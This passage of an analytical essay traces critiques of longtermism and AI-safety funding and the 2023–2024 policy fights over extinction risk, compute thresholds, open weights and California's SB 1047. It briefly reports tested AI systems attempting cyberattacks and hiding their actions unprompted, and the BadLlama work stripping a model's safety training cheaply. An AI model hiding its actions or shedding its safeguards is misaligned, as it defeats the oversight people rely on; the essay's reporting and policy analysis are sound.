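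Still, democratic checks often come late. Indians voted after the sterilisations, and Cremer and Kemp's own example of a harmful emergency law, the US Patriot Act, passed an elected Congress 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Slow deliberation might have improved that law, but frightened governments skip that step. Cremer and Kemp also do not explain who would convene an assembly for the whole world or what would happen if a powerful state ignored it. The Baruch Plan failed because of the same difficulty.

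A longtermist can add that the people with most at stake are not yet born and will have no seats in an assembly. Cremer and Kemp present evidence that longtermist views are rare, citing a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. This does not answer the objection because, as they concede, an unpopular theory may be true. A stronger answer is that future people have not authorised philosophers or AI companies to represent them either. Assemblies would at least require those who claim to speak for future people to persuade somebody outside their own field.

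### Harm in the name of the future

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre, argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) that longtermism could excuse almost any harm in the present if the future at stake were large enough.

Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who might one day live in our part of the universe. That share is 10 billion people, so anyone who decides by numbers alone must choose them. Torres finds the same attitude in Bostrom's description of past wars and plagues as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This attitude could also explain why Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to the field, said that climate change is not an existential risk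 unless warming becomes self-reinforcing. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at one in a thousand, and from AI at one in ten.

An argument for neglecting people becomes an argument for harming them only with a further premise, that no moral rule forbids sacrificing some people for a larger total. To someone who accepts that premise and expects 10¹⁶ future lives, killing a million people would seem justified if it lowered extinction risk by more than one part in ten billion, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ is a million. But if the killing also raised the risk of a war that wiped out humanity by the same amount, the gain would vanish and, by the same calculation, the killing would be wrong. Nobody can measure either change in risk, so a ruler could choose numbers that gave the answer they wanted.

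Most longtermists do not accept the extra premise. Bostrom called his rule a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends, and Greaves and MacAskill's argument is about where to spend money, which does not require injuring anyone. These are good replies to the charge that longtermism demands atrocities, but weaker replies to the charge that others could misuse it, because the duties that would prevent an atrocity come from outside the longtermist calculation.

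Torres's most concrete evidence is a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first. The two statements are consistent, since a given sum usually saves far more lives in a poor country. But the passage shows how concern for the distant future can lead someone to favour people in rich countries because those countries are rich.

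Torres gives no case in which a longtermist injured people because of this argument. The evidence comes from published texts and from reports of pressure on critics, including three colleagues who withdrew from joint work with Torres. Officials can also excuse coercion without citing astronomical numbers, as they did in India in 1976 by appealing to fear of population growth.

### What longtermism leaves alone

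The philosopher Alice Crary traces the problems with longtermism to effective altruism, the movement it grew out of, which MacAskill and Ord helped found in Oxford. Effective altruists try to do the most good by using reasoning and evidence. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary argues that their method makes unjust institutions hard to see. The method compares single actions, such as handing out medicines, by how much well-being they produce, as if from a viewpoint outside any society. She thinks someone who starts from that viewpoint will miss injustices such as racism, which depend on history and on relations between groups.

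Crary notes that when MacAskill and Ord write about climate change, they discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the economic system in place. She argues that this suits billionaire donors, who can see themselves as saviours without asking whether the system that made them rich also caused the danger. Her argument does not depend on anyone being insincere, and she accepts that many longtermists believe what they say.

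Defenders of effective altruism such as Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer reply that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from assessing social movements or using evidence from sociology and political theory. Crary answers that their detached viewpoint itself disqualifies them. That seems too strong, since someone can judge outcomes impartially and still study the history of slavery to find out why some people are worse off. MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty because the practical advice that follows is to donate to effective charities. Her complaint fairly describes what longtermists have done, but MacAskill's statement counts against her claim that their theory prevents them from thinking of anything else.

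The complaint has some force when applied to AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was trying to make a leading AI company more careful, and it accepted that private companies would build the technology.

Singer shares some of Crary's doubts about longtermism, though not about effective altruism. He argues that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome, and if it isn't, the help will still have done good. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues take up Crary's complaint about institutions and say that ethical criticism of AI should start with the power of the large technology companies.

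### Eugenics and the TESCREAL label

Torres later worked with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks they find common in Silicon Valley. The first four are transhumanism; extropianism, an optimistic early form of transhumanism; singularitarianism, whose followers expect machine intelligence to transform the world abruptly; and cosmism, whose followers look forward to minds spreading through the universe. The other three are rationalism (the movement to improve human reasoning centered on the web forum LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism.

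Their full paper, published in April 2024, argues that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but that AGI has no defined task, so nobody can establish that it is safe. It says companies should build narrower tools instead. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres argue that the habit of ranking people by intelligence survived, and that talk of safety and benefiting humanity now helps AI companies centralise power and escape accountability.

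One objection is that an idea's origins do not show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which is still valid. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label "TESCREAL" is informative, and objects that it merges very different philosophies into a single movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist but was apparently "great friends with them".

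The history of eugenics is still a good reason to examine closely any current argument that assumes intelligence measures the worth of a life. Some proposals for enhancing human beings may depend on something like that assumption, but the argument that AI could kill everyone does not. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending to prevent catastrophes assumes only that Americans alive today do not want to die.

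The label is also a poor guide to how much power the people it covers want regulators to have. It includes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto called for faster AI development, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, who wants a worldwide halt. Gebru and Torres answer that both camps believe in a coming machine superintelligence and use visions of paradise or apocalypse to justify their projects. Both men do believe in it, but Yudkowsky's position would give a regulator a great deal of power over AI and Andreessen's almost none. The engineering argument is more useful to a regulator because anyone can assess it without knowing the intellectual history behind the label.

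The dispute has continued since 2024. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) repeats much of Cremer and Kemp's critique but acknowledges that the field contains divergent views. In May 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said it ignores much of the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on the reader.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign of the field's roots in eugenics. However, each paper could go into only one category, and their definitions put discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper mainly about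 racial bias would therefore have counted as ethics. This explains some of the scarcity of safety papers that mention race, and the figures can't show that eugenics explains the rest.

### How a shared belief becomes expertise

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and methods and whom policymakers consult. The term is not an insult. Peter Haas, who developed the idea, applied it to the atmospheric scientists who were right about the damage to the ozone layer and helped bring about the ban on the chemicals that caused it.

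Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang apply it to people who work on AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Their detailed study is descriptive, not statistical. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, then examine four places where members form and pass on their ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, which hosted a talk on the research, adds that members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the global debate.

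These activities can reinforce one another. For example, a student reads about AI risk on a forum, and a career adviser suggests working on it. A grant pays for the student's first research, and other members of the community cite it. An official looking for an expert then finds someone with publications, a job in the field and respected colleagues. Each step may reward real ability. But people who already believe in the danger make many of the decisions, so someone who rejects it is less likely to apply and may find it harder to advance.

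Forecasts show how this can mislead outsiders. Ten experts who each put the risk at 10 per cent look like ten pieces of evidence, but they may all have read the same books and talked to one another. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For ten people and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 3.6. For a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.2, so the other nine add very little. Nobody knows the correlation among forecasters of AI catastrophe, but a common training and a shared set of forums would tend to raise it.

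Prizes partly counter this criticism. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. Both funders invited disagreement, though Open Philanthropy still chose the questions and the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, which limits what their study can establish. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with fields such as climate science and economics, which also have their own career paths, prizes and favourite forecasts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers differ in having built much of their intellectual life outside universities, and that they may have lost some of academia's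 strengths along with its weaknesses.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A single person coded the papers, and Navaie did not apply the same test to ordinary AI papers. Still, the result gives outsiders who treat publication as proof of expertise a reason to ask whether anyone has repeated the work.

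### The money

Almost all the early money came from a few people who had made fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cremer and Kemp searched its grants database on 1 December 2021 and reported that it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI money concerned existential risk.

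| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million | 2019 |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | tokens worth about $665 million | 2021 |
| FTX Future Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism | $14 million | 2022 |
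| FTX Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy | $15 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | Horizon Institute for Public Service | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND Corporation | over $15 million | 2023 |

The largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, a large amount of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu. The institute recorded the gift at about $665 million, although selling so many tokens at once could have driven down their price. When questioned about its independence, the institute says that the gift was unconditional and serves as an endowment, so it does not need to please any donor. An endowment does protect an organisation from its donors, but it also lets the organisation campaign for years without persuading anyone else to support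 it.

Crary objects to this kind of philanthropy whatever its purpose. Tax exemptions cost the public money that voters could have decided how to spend, and a private foundation answers to very few people. The objection applies equally to the Gates Foundation and to donors who pay for campaigns against AI regulation. It is a reason to reform the tax rules or require more disclosure.

There is some evidence that dependence on a few donors discouraged criticism. Cremer and Kemp said that senior scholars had urged them not to publish their paper because it might offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. MacAskill said publicly that he was sorry and offered to help pay for critical work. Cremer later complained that his team had shown no interest in following up the reforms she proposed. She and Kemp both held posts at institutes that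 received money from such donors, so the donors' influence did not keep critics out entirely. The money did not guarantee status either, since Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

### From access to decisions

Horizon, listed in the table, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in the US government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working in congressional offices and federal agencies, including some involved in AI policy, and described a billionaire-backed network spreading through Washington. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for a belief in existential risk, and lets the offices decide what fellows work on. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

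The placements prove that fellows had access to congressional offices, but not that they changed any office's views. An office that asks for an AI specialist is probably interested in AI already, so the fellow may have had no influence on a bill it later writes. A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one, or compare drafts from before and after the fellow arrived. No one has published such a comparison. Congress also had few AI specialists, and without fellowships its members would have relied more on company lobbyists.

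Mentions in speeches are weaker evidence still. Cremer and Kemp treat a citation of Ord by Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, as a sign of influence. Johnson cited him at the United Nations in September 2021, in a speech urging countries to act on climate change, which Ord ranks well below AI as a risk. Johnson borrowed a memorable comparison without adopting Ord's priorities. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also overstates influence when it cites Ahmed and colleagues for the claim that this epistemic culture drives much of today's policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works and where its members are, which is not enough to show that it drives policy to that extent.

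RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US government, is a more serious case. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, the same year that RAND received grants from Open Philanthropy. Helping to draft an order is much closer to changing a decision than working in the office where it is made. But RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House until 2022, and officials might have consulted him without the grants. The money could have paid for the research behind the advice or made little difference.

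The clearest link between money and a decision is at OpenAI, where Open Philanthropy's grant came with a seat on the board. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board when Karnofsky left in 2021. Two years later she used her formal power as a board member to vote to dismiss Altman, but the decision did not last.

### A warning from inside AI safety

Richard Ngo, an OpenAI researcher who had previously worked at DeepMind, made a more sympathetic version of the complaint in his July 2024 essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He argued that people working on AI safety tend to adopt strategies that increase their own power. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their concerns, and try to keep research and models secret. He called this "structurally power-seeking" and made clear he was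 not accusing anyone of selfishness.

Ngo's explanation is that people who judge actions by their results will often find power useful, and have even more reason to want it if they think that time is short and nobody else will act. His claim resembles the theory of instrumental convergence in AI, and Thorstad's objection to that theory also applies here, since power can be useful to people who still refuse to take it by unacceptable means. Most campaigns raise money or advise ministers. Ngo accepts that every group needs some power to achieve anything. He thinks that AI safety seeks more of it than comparable movements do, but he does not measure this.

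His main concern is that people defend themselves against groups that gather power, whatever those groups intend. He points to hostile journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, and the movement for open AI models, which grew partly in reaction to calls for secrecy. If he is right, winning influence over a few officials can weaken the cause by creating opponents.

Ngo recommended putting more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also recommended valuing people who can respond well to surprises over people who merely hold influential posts. Cremer and Kemp wanted something similar, but for reasons of democratic principle rather than strategy. The advice is hardest to follow for people who expect AGI within a few years, because winning the public's trust takes much longer than placing a fellow in a senator's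 office.

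## Extinction risk enters government, 2023–2024

Fellowships and grants quietly gave people who feared extinction from AI access to government. In 2023 they also campaigned in public, and by the end of the year the White House, the British government and the European Union's lawmakers had all acted on some version of the warning. Officials wrote mostly about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems escaping control, and few repeated the claim that AI could kill everyone. The powers they created were much weaker than the ones campaigners and companies had asked for.

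### Two public statements

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which Buterin had endowed, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The 31,810 signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a co-winner, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning.

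The signatories wrote that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted new regulatory authorities and official tracking of large pools of computing power. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained a week later that they did not want to stop AI research in general. No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Outsiders would have struggled to check compliance, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

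In the second statement, a single sentence, the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023). Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. According to a forum post announcing the *Statement on AI Extinction*, executives from Microsoft and Google had also signed, but none from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. LeCun publicly disagreed with both statements.

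The sentence covers only the first two steps of the argument for giving someone power, that the danger is real and that preventing it deserves priority. It doesn't include a remedy or specify who should have the power, which probably made it easier for the heads of three competing companies to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, mentioned the risk of extinction in her annual address that September.

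### Asking for a licence

Altman had already gone further on 16 May, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some level of capability (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). These are very different powers, since registration lets officials learn who is building what, while licensing lets them refuse permission. Altman also proposed tests before release and some form of international oversight.

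Senators are usually hard on technology executives, but the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, praised Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Some senators from both parties supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Congress never created one. A month after the hearing, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act.

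Amodei, who testified on 25 July, was more specific about the danger and divided the risks by how soon they might arrive (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei, 2023). He thought the long-term risk to humanity as a whole was "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant to make good policy about, so governments should approach it indirectly, by practising on nearer dangers. He considered biology the nearest grave danger. Anthropic and outside experts had found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

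He asked for mandatory safety tests during training and before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, oversee them. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. At the same hearing, Bengio asked for an international regime like that for nuclear technology, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*.

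Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because, after testing the model, it could no longer rule out that it would seriously help a novice trying to make such a weapon. That is weaker evidence than showing that a novice could succeed, and Anthropic was again evaluating its own product.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest proposal for a licence. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary product law might fail: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, users can get around its safeguards, and thieves or the developer can spread copies that nobody can recall.

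They wanted governments to develop safety standards and require companies to report on their models, and only then to consider licences. A licence to release a model would work much like approval for a medicine. They thought a licence to train one might also be necessary, because someone could steal a model, or a company could use it internally, before its release. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and said it could be excessive for the models of 2023. Their list of possible harms included companies gaining too much power, governments abusing theirs, and industry experts bending the rules in their employers' favour. They suggested safeguards, such as subsidies for small developers, and left open which agency should be in charge.

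### Bletchley and the institutes

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU supported the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either on purpose or through failures of control. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention extinction. Sunak was blunter in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), listing "losing control of AI completely" among the extreme risks.

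The United States and China could both sign the Bletchley Declaration because no country had to give anything up. The signatories promised to study the problem and meet again, whereas Baruch had asked governments to hand over their uranium.

The lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak created from a government taskforce. Its job, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to examine and test new kinds of AI. It was not a regulator and could not force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given it access to their models before release. The OECD describes the institute as the template for similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

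In early 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. It also stopped the institute's work on bias and freedom of speech, according to the technology site DIGIT. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. The British institute still tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others before wide release, and Eastern Eye reports that recent tests caught systems attempting cyberattacks and hiding their actions without being told to. The institute's power comes from its expertise, which lets ministers learn what a model does from people who don't work for its maker, provided that the maker cooperates.

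### Counting operations

A regulator who wants to cover dangerous models has to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation, because a developer can calculate that amount in advance. Rules of this kind apply to models whose training computation exceeds a set level, called a compute threshold.

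The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. For a typical language model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words), the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations.

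President Biden set the first national threshold in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to report the training, their security measures and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order described the models of concern as ones that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed all three dangers in a paper that July, the last in almost the same words. The order's drafters had either read the paper or talked to the same people, and this overlap is better evidence of influence than the placement of a fellow in a senator's office.

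Biden's order imposed a reporting requirement but gave the government no power to forbid anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rule.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and is still law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026. The Commission can change the threshold or apply the same duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous, and a developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

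CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) welcomed the EU's AI Act as proof that alarm about extinction had not swayed lawmakers. That is true of most of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and health care. But its preamble lists problems of controlling AI among systemic risks, in language very close to the Bletchley Declaration's.

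Training costs keep most small developers below these thresholds. If a good 2023 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million, and reaching 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. A university or a new company rarely spends that much on a single model.

The threshold is only a rough guide to danger. Amodei told the Senate that training methods become about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, so a fixed American threshold would miss models with the abilities it was meant to catch. It would also cover more models as companies spent more. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data and algorithms can substitute for computation, and treated the threshold as a starting point.

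Thresholds cause a different problem for open weights, the release of a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the American one. Meta could easily afford the paperwork, but some safety duties, such as watching for misuse or switching the model off, can only be met if the developer still controls the model. Meta cannot do this with copies on other people's machines, as OpenAI can with a model on its own servers. If Meta responded by not releasing its next model, a small company that built products on Llama would lose its supply of new models, even though no rule applied to that company directly.

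### The case for open models

Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, for commenting on a draft of the licensing paper. His published response was much harsher. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. He concluded that a regulator who insists on that guarantee must deny people access to the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.

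Howard's next argument implies that the more dangerous people think AI is, the more they should fear licensing. If AI turns out to be merely useful, he argued, licensing is unnecessary and companies may capture a fairly valuable market. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them. Ambitious people will steal the models, join the companies that hold them or seek seats on the licensing board, which might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

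He wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to leave development open so that more people could find and fix problems.

Howard is right that the danger of concentrated control grows with the power of AI. But the danger of giving everyone a copy also grows, and he says much less about that. Anderljung and colleagues only needed restrictions to reduce risk, and a restricted service can stop an unskilled attacker even if it can't stop a spy agency. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from an open Llama 2 model for less than $200. Whether wide access still makes people safer depends on how quickly defenders can act, which can range from days to patch a software flaw to months to make and distribute a vaccine.

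Howard also thought limits on training would be unenforceable, because volunteers could pool their home computers. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect did something similar on a small scale, training a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. By the formula above, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of Biden's threshold. Howard's reassurance that "we have time" relied partly on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent, which now looks too low.

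As the Bletchley summit opened, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published an open letter with more than 70 signatories, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain. The signatories granted that open models can be abused but said the same was true of closed ones. They called it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control could protect against large-scale harm.

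Ng and LeCun also questioned the motives behind the extinction warnings. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which does not fit the claim of a corporate campaign. LeCun's own employer, Meta, was the largest American company releasing open weights and stood to lose from restrictions on them.

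Openness doesn't necessarily spread power very far, either. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that companies use "open" in confusing ways, often as marketing. Anyone can download Llama, but training its successor still takes chips and data that only a few firms have.

### What the experts feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most of the experts worked in the United States, in universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and Congress, and four interviews were in Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone employed by a company that builds general-purpose models. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Under this definition, rules can count as captured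 whether they are too weak or too strict.

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought companies had not yet made enough money from AI to bother building barriers. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer applies, since AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second still applies to anyone hoping to build a leading model, but not to people who modify open ones.

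| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (shaping research and researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what officials learn) | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The interviewer showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, so the counts partly reflect the list. They also measure how many people mentioned a channel, not how well it works. However, lobbying records support the general picture. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

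The interviews provide little evidence that companies invented the fear of extinction to obtain a licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology firms have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for barriers against competitors. It predicts more trouble from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine.

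The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a subtler version of the charge. It argues that even sincere campaigners can teach lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, which gives companies an opening to shape the resulting rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that officials who know little about AI turn for advice to the companies that dominate it. The author list of *Frontier AI Regulation* shows how naturally this happens, although the paper itself warns readers about it.

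### SB 1047

A California bill soon provided a better test than interviews, because companies had to take a position on it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill addressed the danger of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

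Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors each year and protect whistleblowers, but they would not have needed a licence. Early drafts created a state agency to oversee them and made it perjury to lie to the agency about safety. Wiener removed both provisions in August after objections from Anthropic and others, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also eased the burden on developers who release open weights. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would have been responsible for the result.

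OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said that Washington should make such rules and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. Anthropic eventually concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while Ng and LeCun campaigned against it.

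OpenAI had suggested licensing in 2023 but opposed a milder bill in 2024. It may have expected a federal licence to shield it from many state laws, or it may have liked the general idea of regulation more than specific rules. Neither explanation fits the claim that big companies write strict rules to keep small ones out. A startup would have had developer duties under the bill only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million modifying one that the bill already covered.

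Some of the bill's supporters had also warned about concentrated power. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed that an international network of laboratories, rather than one company or country, develop defences against dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that a government restricting AI to a trusted minority could easily overcorrect and produce an entrenched totalitarian regime. These warnings do not show that the bill was harmless, and Hendrycks had a commercial interest because he had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company that might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed this out.

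Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to the compute threshold, saying that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This was nearly the opposite of Howard's complaint, because Newsom thought the bill covered too few developers. Wei and colleagues would also call it capture if pressure from large companies had defeated a good bill. Newsom had certainly heard from those companies, but his reasons were not absurd, and nobody has shown whether the companies' pressure or his stated reasons led to the veto.

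### What survived

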